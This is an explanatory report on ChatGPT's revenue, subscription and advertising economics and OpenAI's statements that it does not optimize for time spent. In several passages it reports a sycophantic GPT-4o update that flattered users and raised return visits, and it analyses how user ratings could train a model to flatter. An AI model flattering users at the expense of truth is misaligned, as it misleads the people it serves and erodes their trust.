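# Whether ChatGPT's business model rewards user engagement

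## ChatGPT's revenue and the meanings of engagement

ChatGPT is an AI assistant that the American company OpenAI released in 2022. A person types or speaks a request, and a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, generates the reply. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), lists homework, travel plans, household budgets, health symptoms and office work among ChatGPT's uses. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026.

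Social media companies get most of their revenue from advertising, and they earn more when people stay longer. OpenAI says it builds ChatGPT to be useful and does not optimize for the time people spend in it. Checking that claim requires knowing who pays OpenAI and for what. It also requires specifying what "engagement" means, because the word covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

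### Who uses ChatGPT and who pays

ChatGPT's weekly users tripled in twenty months. It had about 400 million in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*. The total includes every version of the product, so an employee whose firm buys access counts the same as a student who pays nothing.

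Most of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), relaying a report by The Information on a call with investors, puts paying users at about 8.5% of weekly users, or roughly 100 million people. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI gained about 22 million paying users and 200 million free ones. The paying group has grown faster than the whole. In February, eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported just over 50 million consumer subscribers, then between 5% and 6% of weekly users. If both figures count the same kind of subscriber, the share of users who pay has risen noticeably within a year.

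OpenAI sells ChatGPT in tiers:

- Free costs nothing and carries ads.
- Go is a low-cost subscription that also carries ads.
- Plus and Pro are the higher consumer subscriptions, without ads.
- Business, Enterprise and Education are plans for organizations, also without ads.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this division, which began when ChatGPT started showing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. Only logged-in adults see the ads. Free-tier users can turn them off in exchange for fewer free messages a day, so OpenAI is in effect giving people extra messages for the chance to show them ads.

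Without using ChatGPT, developers and companies can also connect their own software to OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the amount they use. Friar says OpenAI has added usage-based pricing to its workplace subscriptions too.

### Where the revenue comes from

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In November Friar said that business customers and consumers each supplied about half of the company's revenue. Business revenue had doubled over the quarter, while consumer revenue had grown by 20%. Those growth rates imply that consumers supplied a little over 60% of revenue in the second quarter.

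That is close to the 60:40 split in favor of consumers that Friar says OpenAI had at the start of the year. But IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that she told shareholders in August that business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue. She may have been describing a single month or sorting customers differently. An even split is the safer figure to use.

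OpenAI's business and consumer revenue relate to use in different ways. An employer who buys ChatGPT for its staff wants work done, and has no reason to pay more because an employee lingers in a conversation. Metered API revenue does rise directly with use, but much of that use is one program calling another rather than a person chatting. The worry about engagement is therefore mainly about consumer revenue, which comes from subscriptions and ads.

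Most of the revenue figures that reach the public are annualized, or "run rate", figures, which project income from a recent period over twelve months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that the period may be a quarter, a month or a day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes the method as combining income from active subscriptions with a year's projection of metered use. If so, part of the figure is a forecast of how much customers will use the products.

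OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Earlier reports gave higher figures, which Mills (2026) corrected in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI projects revenue of about $35 billion for the whole of 2026, which is lower than the annualized figure because the company was smaller in the spring.

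### How large advertising is

Advertising is a small part of this total but is growing very fast. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* puts annualized ad revenue at $100 million in March 2026. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced a pace of $1 billion. Friar said in early December that the pace had been $2 billion before the holiday season and had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day on November 30. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that advertisers spend unusually heavily around that day, so the pace may not last.

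The August figure is 2% of $50 billion, and the December figure, $3 billion, is 6%. That $3 billion would be about 12% of the consumer half.

Half of the third quarter's revenue is $5 billion. Subtracting ad revenue, which was about $250 million a quarter at the August pace, and dividing the rest among 100 million subscribers gives about $190 a year per subscriber. Dividing ad revenue at the December pace among the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who do not pay gives less than $3 a year per user. Both figures are rough. Go subscribers also see ads, and many free users see none because they are too young or live in countries where OpenAI does not yet sell advertising, so the ad revenue per person who does see ads must be higher. But the gap is so wide that, even if these estimates are well off, OpenAI currently gains far more when a free user becomes a subscriber than when the same person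 looks at more ads.

Advertising could influence ChatGPT's design well before it makes up a large share of OpenAI's income, because companies design for the revenue they expect as well as the revenue they have. Ad revenue grew thirtyfold between March and December, and when sales growth stalled in the autumn, a spokesperson described advertising as "scaling rapidly". OpenAI also has reasons to want more revenue soon. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to the account that 孙 relays, and it plans to list its shares on the stock market in 2027.

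Each reply also costs OpenAI money for computing power, known as the inference cost. Friar calls computing "the scarcest resource in AI". When someone who pays a fixed monthly fee has a long conversation, OpenAI spends more but earns nothing extra that month. A long conversation on the Free tier adds the same expense but also creates more places to put an ad.

### What "engagement" can mean

Engagement is any measure of how much people use a product. Six measures come up often in the argument over ChatGPT, and they are easiest to tell apart when applied to two people.

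Suppose that two people subscribe to ChatGPT. One asks it a tax question every day, gets the answer in two minutes and closes the app. The other talks with it for three hours one Sunday and does not use it again that month. The numbers below are invented and cover four weeks.

| Measure | What it counts | Daily tax question | One long Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Minutes a person passes in the product | 56 | 180 |
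| Messages | Requests a person sends | 28 | 60 |
| Sessions | Separate visits | 28 | 1 |
| Return rate | Share of users who come back within a day, week or month | Back every day | Not back in the period |
| Active users | Different people who use the product at least once in a day or a week | Active on 28 days, in 4 weeks | Active on 1 day, in 1 week |
| Churn | Share of subscribers who cancel in a given period | Stays | Stays |

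The Sunday user is more than three times as engaged as the tax user by time spent, but the tax user is far ahead by sessions, return rate and active days. Neither churn nor its opposite, retention (the share of subscribers who stay), distinguishes them. If OpenAI improved the model so that the tax answer took one minute, that user's time spent would fall by half, while their return rate would stay the same or rise. A company can therefore truthfully deny that it tries to increase time spent while working hard to increase daily visits.

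Message counts are hard to interpret. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reported more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025, or about 30 a week for each weekly user. People send more messages when they find an assistant useful, but also when the first answer was wrong and they have to ask again, or when each reply ends with an offer that invites another request.

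OpenAI announces its active user counts more readily than any other figure, but they are a very coarse measure. A single question in seven days makes someone a weekly active user, so the total rises when new people arrive and barely reflects how much existing users do. The count also depends on the length of the window. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* reported that the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated the app had passed a billion *monthly* users in May 2026. The weekly number was still below a billion at the time. Daily active users are a stricter measure, because only people with something like a habit are counted day after day. Friar wrote in January that both the daily and weekly numbers were reaching all-time highs, but gave neither.

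She was more explicit about why habit matters to the company, writing that as AI systems "move from novelty to habit", "usage becomes deeper and more persistent", and that this predictability strengthens the economics of the business. Her claim is about people coming back and relying on the product for more things, not about how long they spend using it. It shows that OpenAI's finance chief sees a financial benefit in at least one kind of engagement.

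A high return rate is weak evidence that ChatGPT is useful unless something else, such as a survey or an experiment, shows why people return. People tend to come back to things that help them, but they also come back to things that flatter them, keep them company or send them reminders. Someone who opens ChatGPT every evening because it solves problems at work looks the same in the data as someone who opens it every evening out of loneliness.

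A subscriber who rarely opens the app but doesn't cancel scores near zero on every measure of use, pays the full fee and costs OpenAI almost nothing in computing. In any single month, such subscribers are the most profitable customers on the plan. They may not keep paying for long, though, and whether they do largely determines how strongly a subscription business depends on use.

### From usage figures to the assistant's answers

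A company's interest in engagement can shape both the model itself and the features around it, such as notifications, memory of past conversations or suggested next questions.

A *reward signal* is a score that developers give a model's answers during training to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may draw on *user signals*, which are data on how people react to answers, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two responses. In an *A/B test*, a company gives some users a new version of a product and compares their behavior with everyone else's. *Sycophancy* is telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the updated model was sycophantic.

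A commercial motive could alter ChatGPT's answers without anyone at OpenAI intending to deceive. For example, users might give a thumbs up to replies that agree with them, and training on those ratings could produce a more agreeable model. If users returned to that model slightly more often in an A/B test, managers who watch the return rate might approve its release. Each step is plausible but might not happen, because users may tire of flattery, the ratings may carry little weight in training, or staff may block the release for other reasons.

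The inquiry therefore divides into three questions:

1. **Does OpenAI's revenue rise with engagement?** The answer may differ between subscriptions and ads, and between minutes and return visits.
2. **Does OpenAI manage for engagement?** A company can profit from a quantity without setting targets for it, and can also chase one that earns it little. OpenAI's priorities have shifted over time: in December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put revenue ahead of user numbers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*.
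3. **Does that pressure reach the model's answers?** Evidence on this point has to come from how OpenAI trains and tests its models and from how they behave, since neither the accounts nor the targets can settle it.

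## What OpenAI says it optimizes ChatGPT for

OpenAI has said several times since August 2025, in varying wording, that time spent in ChatGPT is not a goal. It has never said this about return visits, and in the first of these statements it said it tracks them.

### The August 2025 post

OpenAI's fullest statement is *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post published on August 4, 2025. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, and OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update three months earlier. OpenAI writes that it does not aim to hold people's attention, and that it wants them to make progress, learn something or solve a problem, "and then get back to your life".

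OpenAI says that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks and that it "care[s] more" about whether people leave having done what they came to do. This ranks finishing a task above those measures, but OpenAI still records time spent. In the same post, it announces reminders to take a break during long sessions, which it could not send without knowing how long sessions last.

OpenAI also writes in the post, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." Its example is ChatGPT Agent, a feature that can book a doctor's appointment or summarize an inbox while the user does something else. The claim suits tasks with a clear end, but it applies less well to another of the post's examples, a person who feels stuck and wants help untangling their thoughts. A long conversation might mean that ChatGPT was helping this person, or that they were making no progress. Neither more nor less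 time reliably indicates success, so OpenAI has a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to avoid using time as a measure.

OpenAI then says that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". So OpenAI rejects one measure of engagement and adopts another in the same post. It also claims that its goals match its users' goals, because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will "subscribe for the long haul".

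Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, helped shape this post and defended it later that month in an interview with Alex Heath of The Verge, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. Turley said that OpenAI had no "particular incentive" to maximize the time people spend. He said the product was free and people who liked it subscribed, adding, "There's no other angle there." When Heath brought up social media, Turley answered that ChatGPT felt different because OpenAI's incentives favored doing the right thing.

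Turley had cared about how often people used ChatGPT long before that. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Turley told them the decision was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

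In the same article, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong explained the company's thinking about return visits in almost the same words as the August post. The article also reports OpenAI's phrase for its aim, "healthy engagement". The phrase makes engagement a goal as long as it is healthy, but OpenAI's statements don't specify when use becomes unhealthy. The August post comes closest with a question that OpenAI says it asks itself: if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured? Staff have to answer that question by judgment because no usage metric can settle it.

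### What the Model Spec forbids

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. In September 2025 it added a section headed "No other objectives", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In the October version of the *Model Spec* (2025), this section forbids the assistant from pursuing any goal that does not follow from its instructions. The first such goal it lists is "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". The rule has the highest level of authority in the document, so even the hidden instructions that OpenAI adds to a conversation may not override it.

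The Spec illustrates the rule with a user on the free plan who is thinking of upgrading but has a limited budget and mostly wants quick coding hints and help with emails. In the good answer, the assistant compares the plans and says that the free one may be enough, whereas in the bad answer it urges the user to upgrade. The assistant may still recommend a paid plan when it clearly fits the user's needs.

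The October list of forbidden goals does not include time spent, but OpenAI presents the list as incomplete. Another section that OpenAI added that month, "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. A model that followed this rule would sometimes have shorter conversations as a result.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described "No other objectives" more broadly, as a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Either OpenAI had reworded the section since October, or it was reading a broader promise into the existing text. OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change on revenue or engagement, though both refer to unlisted minor edits.

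Like "healthy", the word "non-beneficial" distinguishes good engagement from bad. An hour of good tutoring would count as beneficial, while an hour of flattery would not. Whether an hour of chat that a lonely person enjoyed would count depends on who decides what is beneficial, and OpenAI does not explain how it would decide.

The Spec covers less than OpenAI's general statements about ChatGPT, because OpenAI says it applies to the model and not the entire product. A notification or a usage limit could therefore change how much people use ChatGPT without any reply breaking a rule. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec and that training can teach them behavior that contradicts it. For example, a model could learn flattery from users' ratings despite a ban on pursuing revenue.

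### The advertising principles

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said that he hated ads as "an aesthetic choice", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). He also argued that year that ads misalign a company's incentives with those of its users. The center links his apparent change of mind to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

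On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), signed by Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, sets out five principles. The last, "Long-term value", contains OpenAI's clearest denial: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI then says it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

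The January principle is firmer than "care more", but it covers less because it leaves out clicks, which OpenAI had rejected along with minutes in the August post. By January, OpenAI was preparing an advertising business in which clicks would matter, since it gives advertisers the total views and clicks on their ads. The omission may mean little, because the August post was probably referring to clicks around the app. As before, OpenAI made no promise about return visits.

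OpenAI's reasoning had changed more than its wording. In August 2025 Turley said that OpenAI had no incentive to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT. In January Simo promised that OpenAI would not maximize it, and wrote that by building its ad platform on these principles from the start, "we can align our incentives with what people want from ChatGPT". But principles cannot change how ads make money. If longer conversations create room for more ads, OpenAI has an incentive to prolong them, and its managers have to keep choosing not to act on it. In 2024 Altman had objected to the incentive itself. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that the company's restraint will last.

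OpenAI began the test on February 9, and its announcement again had a passage headed "Long-term value". This passage described how ads can help people discover products and how OpenAI would make the ads more relevant. It no longer included the sentence about time spent or the one about putting trust ahead of revenue.

There is little evidence that this was a quiet retreat. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the test put into practice the principles it had already shared. In its March post on the Model Spec, it then repeated the commitment about time, with the "non-beneficial" qualification. However, when OpenAI updated the ad announcement on March 26 and said that its core principles "remain the same", it named independent answers, private conversations and user control, but not time. It did not restore the January sentence in its May and August updates either. OpenAI has not withdrawn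 its flat denial, but its later wording on time is weaker.

### Does revenue follow usefulness?

OpenAI's case that its interests match those of its users has three steps:

1. People come back to ChatGPT because it is useful to them.
2. People who find it useful subscribe and keep subscribing.
3. So OpenAI earns more by making ChatGPT more useful, and its goals are aligned with its users' goals.

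People may return to ChatGPT because it is useful, but they may also return out of habit or attachment. Someone who starts opening ChatGPT every morning because it is useful may keep doing so after a competitor becomes better at the same job, simply because looking for an alternative takes effort. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people use the product more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. The wider range of tasks is some evidence of usefulness, but growing habit would also lead to more frequent use.

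When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the reaction suggested that some users were attached to the older model. Platformer described it as the largest user backlash in the company's history, although it judged the new models clearly better at coding, creative writing and other tasks. Heath read Turley some comments from Reddit, including one from a person who said they had lost their only friend overnight. Turley said he was surprised by how strongly people felt about a particular model.

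If people came back only for performance on tasks, a better model should have pleased them. But not all of the anger came from attachment. OpenAI raised usage limits in response to complaints, and some people may have preferred GPT-4o for their work. Turley said overall use was growing after the launch, so the people who felt bereaved may have been few, or they may have left and been outnumbered by new users. The episode shows that attachment to a model can be intense, but not what share of return visits it explains.

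If every reason for returning to ChatGPT counts as usefulness, including companionship, the return rate cannot show whether ChatGPT is useful, because no result could count against it. OpenAI could argue that companionship is useful to adults who enjoy talking to ChatGPT, and that may be right for many people. Turley did not take this view. He told Heath that being someone's only and best friend was not something he had wanted to build into ChatGPT, and called it "a side effect".

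Return visits can be evidence that ChatGPT is useful overall without showing whether a particular change helped users. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 users come back on a given day, nearly all of them for practical help. The return rate is then decent evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Now suppose that OpenAI tests two updates on separate groups of 1,000 users. One corrects errors in tax answers, the other makes replies more flattering, and each brings back six more people. The return rate rises from 60% to 60.6% in both groups, so OpenAI cannot tell from that rate which update helped anyone.

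This is the case that matters because product teams mostly make decisions about changes. Something close to it happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days of its full release. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in a trial were more likely to come back daily to that version.

The second step, from usefulness to subscription, is plausible for people who need more than the free version offers. But more than nine in ten weekly users do not pay, and presumably many of them find ChatGPT useful. In the Model Spec's example, the free plan serves such a user well, so the most helpful answer may lose OpenAI a sale. The Spec tells the model to put the user's interests first, an instruction that would hardly be necessary if usefulness and revenue always went together.

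People may also pay for reasons other than usefulness. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, Turley said it would be available to Plus subscribers, so a free user who missed the model as a friend had a reason to pay. OpenAI gave up any income from this when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Even if the first two steps held for most people, the third would not follow. Usefulness can raise revenue, but so can flattery, habit and attachment. OpenAI's goals would match its users' goals only if usefulness were the surest way to raise revenue, or at least the way OpenAI chose to raise it.

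OpenAI's best reply is that retention should follow real benefit more closely over a year than over a week. A flattering assistant may bring people back next week, but subscribers decide every month whether to keep paying, and they can choose among several similar products. Someone who acted on a bad idea because ChatGPT praised it has a reason to cancel and to warn others. In the August post, OpenAI says it is improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. Turley similarly told Heath that decisions driven by very short-term metrics usually "run a product into the ground", when explaining why OpenAI would bear the cost of restoring GPT-4o while its usage figures were rising.

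This reply identifies a real commercial reason for OpenAI to avoid flattery. The reason holds only if users notice when ChatGPT has served them badly, and if OpenAI gives long-term evidence more weight than early results when it decides what to release. People who have come to depend on the assistant, or whose false beliefs it has confirmed, may be among the last to notice. They may also be too few to affect retention even if they all leave. The argument therefore explains well why a subscription business would not pad conversations to fill time. It is a much weaker reason to trust return visits as evidence that ChatGPT helps users, because subscribers pay the same fee whatever their reason for returning.

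### Which statements an outsider could check

OpenAI's statements differ a great deal in how far anyone outside the company can test them.

| Statement | What would test it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not push paid plans | Ask ChatGPT about upgrading many times, varying the person's needs and budget | Anyone with an account |
| The assistant avoids encouraging emotional reliance | Hold long scripted conversations and have people rate the replies | Independent researchers |
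| Less time is often a sign that ChatGPT worked | Time people on set tasks and check whether they succeeded | Researchers who recruit their own participants |
| Return visits show usefulness | Ask people why they came back, or pay some to stop for a month and see what they miss | Researchers who recruit their own participants |
| OpenAI does not optimize for time spent | Examine training methods, release decisions and staff goals | OpenAI, or a court or regulator that obtains its records |

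OpenAI made behavioral testing easier in March 2026 by releasing Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. Because the examples are few, a model could pass them and still break a rule in ordinary use. Tests through the API would also miss memory, custom instructions and other features of the ChatGPT app, so upselling is best checked in the app, from a free account.

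The denial about time spent is the hardest to check, partly because "optimize" can mean rewarding something in training, releasing whichever version scores best on it, or setting it as a target for staff. OpenAI could leave time spent out of training and still let it influence which version is released. The January principle does not specify which of these activities it covers.

Public knowledge of such decisions comes largely from people inside the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously, and learned that the company had an internal goal for daily active users.

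## What subscription revenue rewards

Subscribers pay the same each month however many messages they send, so extra use lowers OpenAI's profit for that month. That use pays off only if it leads someone to subscribe or keeps a subscriber from cancelling.

### The arithmetic of a flat fee

The profit that OpenAI can expect from a subscriber over the whole subscription is roughly:

lifetime margin = (monthly price − cost per message × messages per month) ÷ monthly churn

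The part in brackets is what OpenAI keeps each month after paying for computing. Dividing it by churn gives a lifetime total, because if 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months. The formula leaves out salaries, research and app-store fees, and is valid only if churn stays constant.

This example compares two subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus*. The other figures in the example are invented, including a computing cost of 1 cent a message.

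| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a month | 300 | 1,500 |
| Computing cost a month | $3 | $15 |
| Margin a month | $17 | $5 |
| Monthly churn | 10% | 4% |
| Average stay | 10 months | 25 months |
| Lifetime margin | $170 | $125 |

The heavy user stays two and a half times as long as the light user but is still worth less. The two would be worth the same only if the heavy user's churn fell to about 2.9% a month, an average stay of 34 months.

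OpenAI could still gain if the light user sent more messages. Suppose a new feature leads that person to send another 100 a month. The extra dollar of computing cuts the monthly margin from $17 to $16, and the feature pays for itself if churn falls from 10% to 9.4%. For the heavy user, the same 100 messages cut the margin by a fifth, so churn would have to fall from 4% to 3.2%. A flat fee therefore gives OpenAI a reason to encourage light users to use ChatGPT more, and a reason to restrain heavy users that grows with their use. OpenAI loses money on anyone who sends more than 2,000 messages a month, and loses more the longer they stay.

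### Published figures for cost and churn

OpenAI does not publish its cost per message, but its total spending gives a rough upper limit. Zitron (2026), who saw audited accounts, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* that the company spent $34 billion that year. In August 2025, users were sending about 3 billion messages a day. If they had sent that many every day of the year, and OpenAI had spent all its money on answering them, each message would have cost about 3 cents. OpenAI spent much of the money on other things, such as research and salaries, so 1 cent is a plausible estimate for an ordinary message and may be too high.

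Churn is better documented because researchers can see it in payment records. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card transactions from 174 million American consumers to track payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. According to the paper's figures, as reported in 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), 77% of OpenAI's customers were still paying one month after their first payment and about 45% after a year. OpenAI had the highest retention of the four companies, but Netflix and Spotify each keep nearly 70% of their subscribers for a year.

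Three other estimates of retention cover different periods and people. In late 2023 OpenAI briefly stopped selling new subscriptions, and the analytics firm Appfigures treated the resulting fall in revenue as a measure of churn. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* gives a six-month retention figure from January 2025 by the data company Earnest Analytics. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to track about 43,000 Americans who were already paying for ChatGPT in December 2025.

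| Source | Who was counted | Still paying | Equivalent monthly churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appfigures, late 2023 | Subscription revenue over about two weeks | Not given | 14% |
| PYMNTS, January 2025 | Plus subscribers | 71% after six months | 5.5% |
| Egan and colleagues, to April 2026 | US cardholders, from their first payment | 45% after a year | 6.4% |
| YipitData, to June 2026 | Existing US subscribers who did not also pay for Claude | 80.4% after six months | 3.6% |

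The last two rows differ partly because many people leave almost immediately. In the card data, 23% of OpenAI's new customers had stopped paying after a month, but later losses average only about 4.8% a month. YipitData's sample had already subscribed, so it included fewer people who were just trying the product. The two methods also err in opposite directions. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that customers in the card data may return later or pay by another route, which would make retention look too low. YipitData says it may miss some cancellations, which would make retention look too high.

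At a monthly churn of 6.4%, the light user in the example would be worth about $265 and the heavy user about $78. That calculation uses the same churn rate for both, but the more important question is whether people who use ChatGPT more are less likely to cancel. These datasets can't be used to answer it because they don't include messages or minutes. OpenAI has both usage and cancellation data and can make the comparison.

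### Heavy users

Heavy use can cost OpenAI more than a subscription brings in. The company launched the Pro plan in late 2024 at $200 a month, with unlimited access to what was then its latest model. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was losing money on the plan because "people use it much more than we expected". He had chosen the price himself and expected to make a profit, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*.

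The possible losses have since grown. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which ran long coding and agent tasks on the plans. The $14,000 is 70 times the fee, but it assumes a subscriber who uses everything the plan allows, so it is not a reliable estimate for the average subscriber.

OpenAI can respond by charging more or by allowing less use. Raising the price is risky because Egan and colleagues find that consumers are highly sensitive to it. In their model, as reported by 凤凰网, a 10% increase would reduce the number of paying users by 46%. By October 2026, OpenAI had instead halved the use included in Pro while keeping the price at $200, according to Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026). The investor Yumei Dou, quoted in Lisa's *Harvard finds just 2.9%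 of Americans pay for AI* (2026), describes flat subscriptions as "squeezed from both sides" by price competition and surging use.

These limits are evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants as much use as possible from everyone. They are weaker evidence about whether it wants people to spend more time on ChatGPT, because computing costs can vary widely for the same amount of a user's time. At 1 cent a message, someone who chats idly for an hour, sending a message every minute, costs OpenAI 60 cents. An agent that works through the night may cost far more while its user sleeps. OpenAI is now selling more of this kind of work. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an always-on agent called Dots reached Plus subscribers in December 2026. The flat fee gives OpenAI only a mild incentive to discourage long idle chats, unless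 they are very frequent.

### Why subscribers stay

In the formula, anything that lowers churn is worth money, so habit and attachment count as much as usefulness. The trouble of switching counts too. For instance, a rival may not have the information about a person that ChatGPT has stored in its memory.

The card data suggest that quality matters a great deal. Egan and colleagues found that switching between providers rose around major model releases, and that people's preferences for a particular company were much weaker than their general taste for AI. YipitData's receipts are consistent with this. Of 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025, 24.7% had kept only Claude six months later, while 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT. Their reasons are unknown, and people who already pay for a rival are not typical subscribers. Still, both patterns would be unlikely if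 most people stayed because of attachment or the trouble of leaving.

Subscriptions can also earn money from customers who no longer value them but fail to cancel. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates how much sellers gain this way, using cases where a subscriber's payment card expired and the person had to act to continue. Many did not renew, as NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* explains. Across ten services, inertia raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, and on average roughly doubled it.

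ChatGPT was not among the services named in NBER's summary, and its high early churn suggests that many people do remember to cancel. Still, the finding complicates the link between revenue and engagement. In the short run, OpenAI might earn more by leaving a forgetful subscriber alone than by sending a notification that reminds them to cancel. But one more useful answer or pleasant conversation could persuade someone who uses ChatGPT a little and is unsure about renewing to keep their subscription.

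In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the rate at which OpenAI's subscribers left "remains a challenge". That gives the company a strong reason to build a product people want to keep, but a much weaker reason to care how much time they spend using it, unless more time makes them less likely to cancel.

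### Free users and cheaper plans

A free user pays nothing, so OpenAI bears the cost of every message in the hope of earning something later. Leaving ads aside, the user's expected value to OpenAI is the probability that they will subscribe times a subscriber's lifetime margin, minus the cost of their free messages. At 1 cent per message, someone who sends 30 messages a week, about the average in August 2025, would cost $15.60 a year. If a subscriber's lifetime margin is $170, OpenAI breaks even when about 9% of such users subscribe within the year.

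Extra use by a free user can therefore raise OpenAI's revenue, unlike extra use by a settled subscriber. Plus has higher message limits than Free, which are worth paying for only if someone uses ChatGPT enough to reach the free limits. OpenAI benefits if free users come to rely on ChatGPT and then find the free limits too low, but users who stay just below those limits for years cost it money.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) formally models this trade-off. Each time a non-subscriber asks a question, the provider can show ads or give up that income to offer a better experience, which serves as a "bridge toward subscription". In the model, showing no ads is most attractive when the user is close to subscribing, and stronger competition makes it more attractive in general. The model supports OpenAI's argument that a subscription business has reason to impress free users,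 but it doesn't follow that the responses that impress users are good for them.

Cheaper plans bring in less money to cover the cost of heavy use. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%*, quotes a report by The Information on OpenAI's forecasts from the start of the year. The company expected Plus to shrink from 44 million subscribers to about 9 million during 2026, and Go to grow from 3 million to 112 million. Go costs $8 a month in the United States and around $5 in countries such as India. OpenAI was still short of its forecast in early December, when it had just over 100 million paying users, including those on business plans.

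If each message costs 1 cent to compute, a Plus subscription covers its computing costs up to 2,000 messages a month, an $8 Go subscription up to 800, and a $5 Go subscription up to 500. If fees were the only revenue, OpenAI would have more reason to limit conversations on Go than on Plus. But Go also carries ads, which can offset the cost of a long conversation.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

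GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a warm and often flattering manner, is the clearest case of user attachment affecting what OpenAI sold to subscribers. Users protested when OpenAI removed the model at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours after an overwhelming number of requests from paying customers. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Only paying users got the model back, and he said OpenAI would watch how many of them used it before deciding when to retire it.

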